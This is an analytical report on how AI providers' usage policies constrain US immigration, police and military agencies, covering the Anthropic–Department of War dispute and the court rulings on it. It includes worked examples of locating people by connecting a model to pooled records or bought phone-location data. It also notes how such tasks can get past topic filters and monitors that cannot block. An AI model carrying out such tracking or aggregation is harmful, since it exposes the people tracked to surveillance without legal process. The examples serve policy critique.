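Police would have the most trouble with rules that require consent. Suspects do not consent to surveillance, so the Google and Microsoft rules, read literally, would bar even a search that a judge had approved. OpenAI's rule refers to "authorisation", which can come from a court or a statute, so an agency could satisfy it much more easily. Microsoft's ban on facial recognition applies to police departments, and whether ICE counts as one is open to argument. OpenAI names migration as a field where a human must review decisions. An immigration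 office using most of the other models would have to work out whether a general rule about decisions or rights covers its case.

Several companies also make exceptions to their usage policies. Google allows them where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Meta bars military use of its Llama models but has let US national security agencies and their contractors use them since November 2024. Agencies can also run Meta's models on their own computers, where Meta cannot monitor or block their use.

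The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of an exception. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits that the company and the department disputed that winter. The court found that the policy was purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model.

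Limits inside the model can vary by customer as well. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Few people would object to that for a health agency, but a provider could do the same for a police force without announcing it. A contract can also override the published policy. GSA issued its own AI terms for new contracts in October 2026 (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

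### What the agencies do with the models

ICE is working on nearly 45 uses of AI, more than half of which appeared in the six months after July 2025, according to FedScoop. Many do not involve a general-purpose model. The table below covers the main uses that do, plus two that run on specialised software but an agency could try with a general-purpose model. The companies have not published rulings on these uses, so the last column applies the general wording of their policies.

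| Use | Who does it | Under the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising, sorting and translating tips | ICE, since May 2025 | Allowed |
| Translating immigration interviews | ICE, since June 2025, with Microsoft Azure | Allowed, with human oversight |
| Drafting reports | Local police and immigration agents | Allowed, if an officer checks the facts |
| Extracting addresses from warrants and criminal records | ICE, for its ELITE map of possible deportation targets | Unclear: reading a document is allowed, but locating a person may count as tracking |
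| Ranking tips by threat | FBI | Unclear: depends on whether the score attaches to the tip or the person |
| Searching public sources for leads | ICE | Unclear: probably barred by Anthropic if it follows a particular person |
| Scoring how likely someone is to abscond | ICE, 2019 to 2026, with specialised software | Probably barred by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Naming a stranger from a photograph | ICE, with the Mobile Fortify app | Barred by Anthropic; barred by OpenAI if done in real time in public |

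ICE's tip tool writes a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its original language, and suggests a category from a fixed list. Analysts can have the full text of a foreign-language tip translated. DHS classes the tool as not high-impact, and it saves staff from reading every tip in order of arrival. But analysts see the summary first, and if it turns "I think my neighbour's papers have expired" into "neighbour has expired papers", they start with a false impression.

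The FBI gives every tip a lead value to bring the most threatening ones to the top, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*. Patel, the bureau's director, says this helped stop a planned school massacre in North Carolina, and that people alone could never review the thousands of tips that arrive each week. That is a good reason to rank tips, which can be done without ranking the people named in them.

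In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera footage in which an immigration agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and some photographs and had it write the narrative of a use-of-force report. She thought this might explain why some agents' reports were inaccurate. According to the Potomac Officers Club's *How ICE Uses AI*, ICE's assistant director, Matthew Elliston, has said that law enforcement must keep a human in the loop for critical decisions. There was a human in the loop in the Chicago case, but that person was the agent who asked ChatGPT to write the account.

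Public lists of these agencies' AI uses are unreliable. Records released in a lawsuit show that ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, while DHS's inventory listed 23, according to Lawfare. *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number it has published. DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline for putting safeguards on high-impact tools. *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that DHS deleted the safeguard fields without explanation and moved ICE's licence plate analysis tool back to "pilot" status, which can exempt a tool from the minimum safeguards, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*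 (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE fall short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

DHS's October 2026 AI policy also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses, as Wilkinson reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026).

ICE is building STELLA, a platform on which its developers can connect language models to documents and test new tools. When FedScoop asked which companies were involved, the agency said it was still finalising the models, according to Wilkinson's *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (2026). ICE is therefore building a platform for creating new uses before it has settled which company's usage policy will govern them.

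### The dispute of September 2025

Anthropic once barred "any law enforcement application", with exceptions. It later extended a short list of permitted police uses, such as call centre support and summarising documents, to more countries, according to its *Updating our usage policy*. In 2025 it replaced the list with simpler wording, which its *Usage policy update* describes as a clarification that changed nothing. It still restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring.

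The new wording took effect on 15 September 2025. Two days later, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had refused contractors working with federal law enforcement an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. Two senior officials, speaking anonymously, worried that the company was enforcing its policy based on politics and using vague terms so that it could interpret them broadly. One complained that it was making a moral judgment about how the agencies did their jobs. Anthropic declined to comment.

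The officials had a point that the policy was vague, because it did not define domestic surveillance. An agency that pays for a model needs to know in advance whether it can use the model to read a suspect's messages under a warrant. OpenAI's policy at the time banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that lawful police monitoring was allowed. But such a ban adds little to the law, since monitoring without legal authority is usually already illegal. A provider that wants to limit police further has to forbid something the law allows, and officials will then object that the company is unelected.

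The charge of political bias is harder to judge. Neither side published the requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contractors wanted to follow a few named suspects or search the records of thousands of people. The officials also did not point to a case in which Anthropic had allowed the same use under an administration it preferred. Anthropic did not refuse all government work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that national security agencies were using Claude for work such as cybersecurity.

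Albergotti compared the model with Microsoft Office, whose maker does not ask whether an agency uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. Eight days after the article appeared, Microsoft cut off cloud storage and AI services to the Israeli ministry for breaking its terms. Microsoft therefore does restrict how agencies use some of its products, though perhaps not spreadsheets.

Anthropic's refusal had force partly because the contractors could not easily switch to another provider. The officials said that in some cases Claude, through Amazon's government cloud, was the only leading model cleared for top secret work. Unit 8200, by contrast, could take its recordings to another cloud company. The refusal also depended on the contractors first describing what they wanted to do. If a contractor had gone ahead without asking, on a system Anthropic could not see, Anthropic would have had no request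 to refuse.

### From summary to tracking

Most disputes over these policies are about what to call a task, but a task can change while its name stays the same. Suppose an ICE analyst receives a tip that a man named Daniel works without papers at a bakery. She pastes the tip into an assistant, asks for a summary and gets two lines. All six companies would probably allow this.

Her agency then connects the assistant to records from elsewhere in government:

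- a wage report with the bakery's address and his hours;
- a housing file that lists him in his sister's flat;
- clinic bills dated the first Tuesday of each month;
- camera sightings of his sister's car.

An analyst types "Summarise what we hold on this man". The assistant gives the analyst enough information to find him, replying that Daniel starts work at five on weekdays, lives with his sister, and seems to have a standing Tuesday clinic appointment that she drives him to.

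A filter that checks for forbidden topics would pass both requests. The agency changed the data behind the request, which the provider may be unable to see. Anthropic's rule against tracking a person's location without consent plausibly covers the second answer, but to enforce it, the company would have to see the answer and know why the analyst wanted it. On the model version the Defense Department used, a monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

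As in the invented county, staff time no longer limits the search. Analysts working by hand would look up only the people in the most serious tips, but the assistant can run the same request on every tip overnight.

404 Media's *ICE Plans Central Database of Health, Labor, Housing Agency Data* describes a document on ATrac, a tool ICE has planned that would combine data from the labour, health and housing departments and the tax service to find people to deport.

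Refusing all such summaries would do harm too, because a social worker looking for a missing child's relatives might make the same request. A provider could instead limit which records an agency may connect to the model. That rule would be cruder, but an auditor could check it by reading the system's settings, without seeing anyone's searches or guessing at an analyst's motives.

### Who is responsible under the EU's AI Act

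If Daniel lived in the EU and the police were investigating him for a crime, the AI Act would treat the two summaries differently. The tip summary would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because software that only prepares material for a human assessment can be exempt. But a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour or movements. The list includes profiling during a criminal investigation, assessing the risk of irregular migration, and helping officials decide asylum or visa applications.

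Under Article 25, a customer that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. A police force that did this would, among other things, have to write technical documentation and have the system assessed before using it. It would also have to register the system, though police and migration authorities register in a section that the public cannot read.

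The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but it must normally give the new provider information, technical access and help. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A police force that ignores such a ban may then have to document, without the original provider's help, a model it did not build and may be unable to inspect. Separate rules still require makers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limits to firms that build on them.

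Article 25 works best when an agency builds something, such as an assistant connected to case files. Its application is less clear when one officer types a question into an ordinary chat window. The officer has used the system for a new purpose, but it would be hard to argue that the force has put a new system into service. General-purpose models make this kind of use easiest, and the Act does not specify how many such questions amount to a change of purpose. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk rules would also delay the agency's new duties.

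Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever kind of body uses them. This exclusion covers an army's assistant as well as one that a private contractor runs only for an intelligence service.

The Act excludes military AI systems only if they are used exclusively for excluded purposes. According to its recitals, a system sold for both military and police work falls under the Act, and a military system that someone later uses for law enforcement must comply from then on. A provider therefore cannot exempt a model from the rules for police by also selling it to the army. The purpose of use matters more than who signed the contract, which suits a product that many agencies share.

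The harder cases arise inside one police force. A detective might use the same assistant to investigate a burglary and, at the request of the domestic security service, a suspected spy. The burglary search is subject to the EU AI Act, but the spy search could be exempt if it ran on a system reserved for national security. The government benefits from this exemption and is usually the first to decide whether a task counts as national security. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled, in cases about phone data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. A court can apply that principle only if someone learns of the search and challenges it.

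## Anthropic and the US Department of War: two restrictions and a government-wide ban

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. The dispute was with only one customer, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025), but within days agencies that oversee nuclear plants and mortgage finance had also cut Anthropic off. The company sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in September under a different statute.

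### A looser policy for the military

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Those companies agreed to the looser usage policy already described, which always contained the two restrictions.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these restrictions were only contractual, based on evidence the government did not dispute. Anthropic hands over a finished model and does not run it. It cannot read the Department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself, so to update it Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud companies would test before anyone used it.

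Suppose an analyst loads the phone records of everyone in Ohio into Claude Gov and asks who has been calling the organisers of a protest. That would almost certainly break the policy, but Anthropic would not know. If a whistleblower told the company, it could complain, go to court or stop supplying new models, but the analyst could keep using the old one. The model's training might lead it to refuse, but Anthropic does that training before delivery, and the model may be unable to determine whether the records belong to Americans.

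For about two years the Department accepted these terms. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The Department's records contain no mention of a supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### From a new platform to an ultimatum

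In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing Claude's use on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing the Department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

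Amodei defended the restriction on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance restriction by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the reliability objection, but it would strengthen the surveillance objection. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the restrictions would contradict its founding purpose.

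In February the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement reported by the radio station WFMD that the Department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that work without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who would decide which uses to allow. On 9 January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have undercut that order.

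Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

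Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant the requested access. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

### From one customer to the whole government

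At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Department to apply the label. He also wrote that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, read literally, covered work unrelated to defence.

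The agencies moved quickly. The court record shows these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | GSA | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared site for federal staff |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 27 February | Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced an end to all use |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
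| 2 March | Treasury | Announced an end to all use |
| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Early March | Department of Homeland Security | Ordered blocks on Anthropic's tools for all staff |
| Early March | National Nuclear Security Administration | Issued stop-work orders to Anthropic |

State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor.

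A mortgage regulator's use of Claude has nothing to do with military targeting, but the ban spread from one agency to another, much as uses do in function creep. Agencies cited the president's order rather than any problem they had found with the product. The government's shared purchasing arrangements made this easier. When GSA suspended the models on USAi, it removed them for every agency that reached Claude through the site.

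One of Anthropic's partners, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with the company, switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they lasted, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government could therefore put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the contract in dispute was worth.

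### What carried on

The military kept using Claude. In his post, Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The government was calling Anthropic a danger to military systems while insisting that it keep supplying them. A phase-out can make sense when staff depend on a product, but it fits poorly with a fear of imminent sabotage.

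Negotiations also continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal.

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials at several agencies. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, began deploying it. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules for other agencies to use it, and on 17 April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. The government gave the California court no evidence explaining why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

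On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored how things stood before the president's post. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, though the order did not require anyone to buy it. GSA later agreed a new discount with Anthropic.

### Two labels under two statutes

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the Department had in fact made two separate designations, under two statutes with similar wording.

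Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after concerns in 2010 that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is broader. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to deny or disrupt its use.

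The 2018 Act also gives the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions made under it. A company has 60 days from notification to file there (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, challenging the 2018 Act designation in Washington, D.C., and the older-law designation, the president's order and Hegseth's post in California.

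Both labels drew on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. He argued that the risk grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then turned hostile in the press, and then questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. He warned that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

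Lin found little evidence for the more serious claims. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December, at which Anthropic said the Department could call it in real time to request an exception to a restriction. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the rules. The complaint about military operations concerned a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the ban, Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to that use.

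### The California ruling

Lin ruled on 27 August that the ban and the older-law label were unlawful, and gave three main grounds.

One ground was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for protected speech, and Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about AI and surveillance were protected even though they arose from a contract negotiation. She pointed to the wording and timing of the government's actions. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" in his post, Michael complained about the press in his memo, and the ban came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Nobody at the Department had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

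The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the term would have brought the same result without any publicity. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had argued in their filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever contract it signed. If that was the real fear, accepting the term would not have removed it. Even so, Hegseth's ultimatum is evidence for the government's claim, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted one clause and did not ask it to stop talking to journalists.

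She also found that the ban breached due process, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the claims before it took effect and no urgency excused this. A hearing could have mattered, because the memo assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later stopped defending. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that the company might shut off or alter the model during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions.

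Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had misread the older statute. Congress had aimed it at covert acts by hostile parties, and openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage. The Department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. The law requires the Secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and his six identical letters named none. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

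Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and one claim failed against some agencies because she found they had taken only interim steps. She also accepted that the Department "is undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government could therefore still stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement decisions.

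### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. They agreed to decide the case quickly.

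The court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk under the 2018 Act. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred a use in a military operation abroad. The Department could not be sure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

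The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, it found that the Department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to respond. The 2018 Act lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons. On free speech, the majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company supported stricter regulation of AI.

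The majority's emphasis on training and Lin's finding that the restrictions on the military were only contractual can both be true. Anthropic trains general principles into its models, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and separately sets terms on what customers may do. It could not enforce the terms against the Department, but training can make a model refuse a request that the terms allow. The government's main example in California was Claude's refusal of some of the CDC's prompts, but that was the commercial version. The Department tests each version of Claude Gov before using it.

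Testing cannot cover every situation, which supports the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These concerns are a good reason for an army to be careful about AI, but a weaker reason to exclude only Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model of this kind. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depends on its restrictions and on how much the Department trusted it.

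Judge Karen Henderson's dissent concerned the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the earlier hearing, she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The strongest support for her objection is the Act's wording, which lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions before other kinds of manipulation. If "manipulate" covers only acts of a similar kind, it is hard to apply to a restriction that the supplier announces in advance.

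### Why both rulings can stand

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | The president's order, Hegseth's post and the older-law label | The exclusion under the 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Too late, with no urgency to excuse it | Fair |
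| Result | Ban and label unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The rulings concern different government actions. Lin had no power over an exclusion under the 2018 Act, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the government-wide ban. The statutes also differ, so a company could pose a risk under the 2018 Act without being the "adversary" that the older law requires.

The courts reached different constitutional conclusions about much the same events. Lin found that, even if the government had mixed motives, it would not have acted without the wish to punish Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit traced the exclusion to the refused term. Neither court has to follow the other. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

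A company that builds fighter jets for the Department and airliners for commercial customers may use Claude on the airliners but not on the fighter jets, because the exclusion covers only work performed for the Department (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Civilian agencies may use Claude but do not have to.

The boundary may be hard to keep in practice. A company may not know which of its engineers used Claude for code that later went into a military product, so the safest course is to stop using Claude altogether. Blank Rome lawyers' advice to contractors included assessing that option, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many contractors stop out of caution, much of the boycott that Lin ruled unlawful will happen anyway.

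It is less clear how much business the Department has ended. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But in the California case, the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The Department's removal order of 5 March set a 180-day limit, which expired at the start of September.

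### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's argument does not depend on showing that Anthropic meant harm. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes this argument most clearly. The institute, which filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the public, and that a vendor that can withhold technology, alter it or attach conditions to its use can create an operational risk without intending sabotage.

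A swarm of drones could approach a ship defended by Claude faster than the crew could approve each shot. The crew would have seconds to decide, and it is debatable whether shooting down unmanned aircraft counts as lethal autonomous warfare. If they needed Anthropic's permission for an exception, as Michael understood the proposal of 4 December, a company executive could affect whether the ship survived. A commander could reasonably reject that arrangement even if he fully trusted the executive.

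But a badly drafted clause can be rewritten. The parties could have exempted drone defence in advance, and they were still exchanging drafts in March. Anthropic also had much less than a veto in practice. It could not have stopped the ship from firing, because its restrictions were contractual and it had no access to the model. The crew could have acted and left the legal dispute for later. Only a refusal by the model itself could have stopped them, and tests before deployment should reveal many such refusals.

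A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Department invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The government answered that ordinary procurement would not exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is its best practical point, because a general-purpose model can be inside many products that the Department buys from other companies. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracting with suppliers the government has excluded.

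The government also argued in California that it had acted only as a contracting party, which gives it more freedom to respond to what its suppliers say. According to Lawfare's account of the hearing, Lin asked whether that could still be true if the purpose was to make a public example of one company. The argument supports the decision to stop using Claude in weapons systems, but it does not explain why the mortgage regulator had to stop using it or why an airline supplier should.

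Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in Washington. Their signatories included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, a former defence secretary and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. Support from former military and defence leaders makes it harder to claim that national security plainly required the exclusion, though the number of briefs does not settle the legal question and some of the supporters had a commercial interest.

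This does not show that Anthropic should have the final say on surveillance. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do, and if he is right, Congress could change the law for every supplier. Until then, a contractual limit applies only to the company that insists on it, and rivals may accept the terms it refuses.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the decision in California.

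Other technology companies have reason to want the ruling reversed. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the Department. That would matter for usage restrictions, because the public learned of this dispute through leaks, press interviews and Amodei's statement, and would have no such record if a supplier gave up a restriction quietly.

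On 2 March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called Hegseth's designation "a show of force that will not stick". They were right about his ban on all commercial dealings, which the government did not defend in court, but the narrower exclusion under the 2018 Act has lasted. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit had not decided on the rehearing request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and agreeing to rehear the case would not mean that Anthropic had won.

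## Contracts for "any lawful use": OpenAI, Google, xAI and the US civilian agencies

Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its model for every lawful purpose, but its main competitors agreed to allow it. An "any lawful use" term restricts a government only as much as the law already does. American surveillance law has large gaps, and OpenAI added wording to its agreement to cover some of them. The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar term for civilian agencies in March 2026 and dropped it three months later.

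### The January order

Hegseth's order of 9 January 2026 was part of a new AI strategy for the Department. It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every Department contract for AI services. Hegseth also told officials to use models without usage policy limits that might restrict lawful military work.

Before the order, an agency had to persuade the provider to allow any use that its usage policy barred. Afterwards, a provider that wanted a limit had to persuade the Department, whose contracting staff had been told to leave limits out. The order applied the same rule to a chatbot that answers questions about pay and a model that helps choose targets.

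The Department had practical reasons for wanting one rule. In the summer of 2025 it had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. If each supplier forbade different things, an officer who switched models halfway through a task would have to learn new restrictions. The law applies to every supplier equally, and military lawyers already advise on it.

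### What the law lets agencies do

The ACLU and another civil liberties group, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), described the gaps in surveillance law in a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. They attached the brief to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed on 16 March.

**Agencies can buy data they would otherwise need a court order to get.** In 2018 the Supreme Court held in Carpenter v. United States that police need a warrant to demand seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Phone apps collect similar information and pass it to data brokers, who sell it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications companies may give the government, but it does not cover brokers.

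The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Department of War, acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which analysts could search without a court order if they had internal approval. The agency said it had given that approval five times. Other military buyers got location data from a company whose code was in a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. The National Security Agency (NSA) bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

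Agencies defend these purchases by reading Carpenter narrowly. The Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the ruling did not address commercial purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has suggested that the seller's consent may be enough, at least when the person concerned is not present to object. It has also conceded that the government "would never have been permitted" to make billions of people carry tracking devices.

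**Agencies can search messages they collected while watching foreigners.** Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The ACLU and CDT count nearly 300,000 targets and hundreds of millions of communications a year. If a target emails a cousin in Chicago, the government also collects the cousin's replies, and analysts can later search for them without a warrant.

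Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 has even less outside supervision, because no court approves it. The brief's most striking figures, such as nearly five billion phone location records a day, come from 2013 press reports and may be out of date. The legal position has not changed, and an agency that collects in bulk abroad will still pick up Americans' data, because that data often travels through or is stored on foreign networks.

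**Agencies can combine what they already hold.** The Privacy Act restricts disclosure between agencies, but its exceptions are broad, and in a 2025 order against "information silos" Trump told agencies to share more. Germany's Constitutional Court treats automated analysis of police files as a separate intrusion that needs its own justification. The ACLU and CDT complain that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has addressed what AI can do with data the government obtained lawfully.

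Suppose a military analyst wants to know who attended a union meeting in Toledo.

1. She opens a commercial dataset of phone locations and draws a box around the hall. It shows 400 phones, identified only by codes.
2. For each phone, she finds where it spends the night, which is usually the owner's home.
3. She matches the addresses with bought or public records and gets names.
4. She searches for those names in messages her agency already holds.

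At 20 minutes a phone, the second and third steps would take her about 133 hours, more than three weeks of work. An AI model connected to the data could finish them in an afternoon. As the agencies read the law, she would not need a judge's approval for the first three steps. The fourth would depend on the rules for each collection, which her agency's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret. An agency would still need an authorised reason for the search, but a vague one can be enough. The Defense Department's 2016 manual lets intelligence staff collect publicly available information about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function requires it, and it counts information for sale as publicly available.

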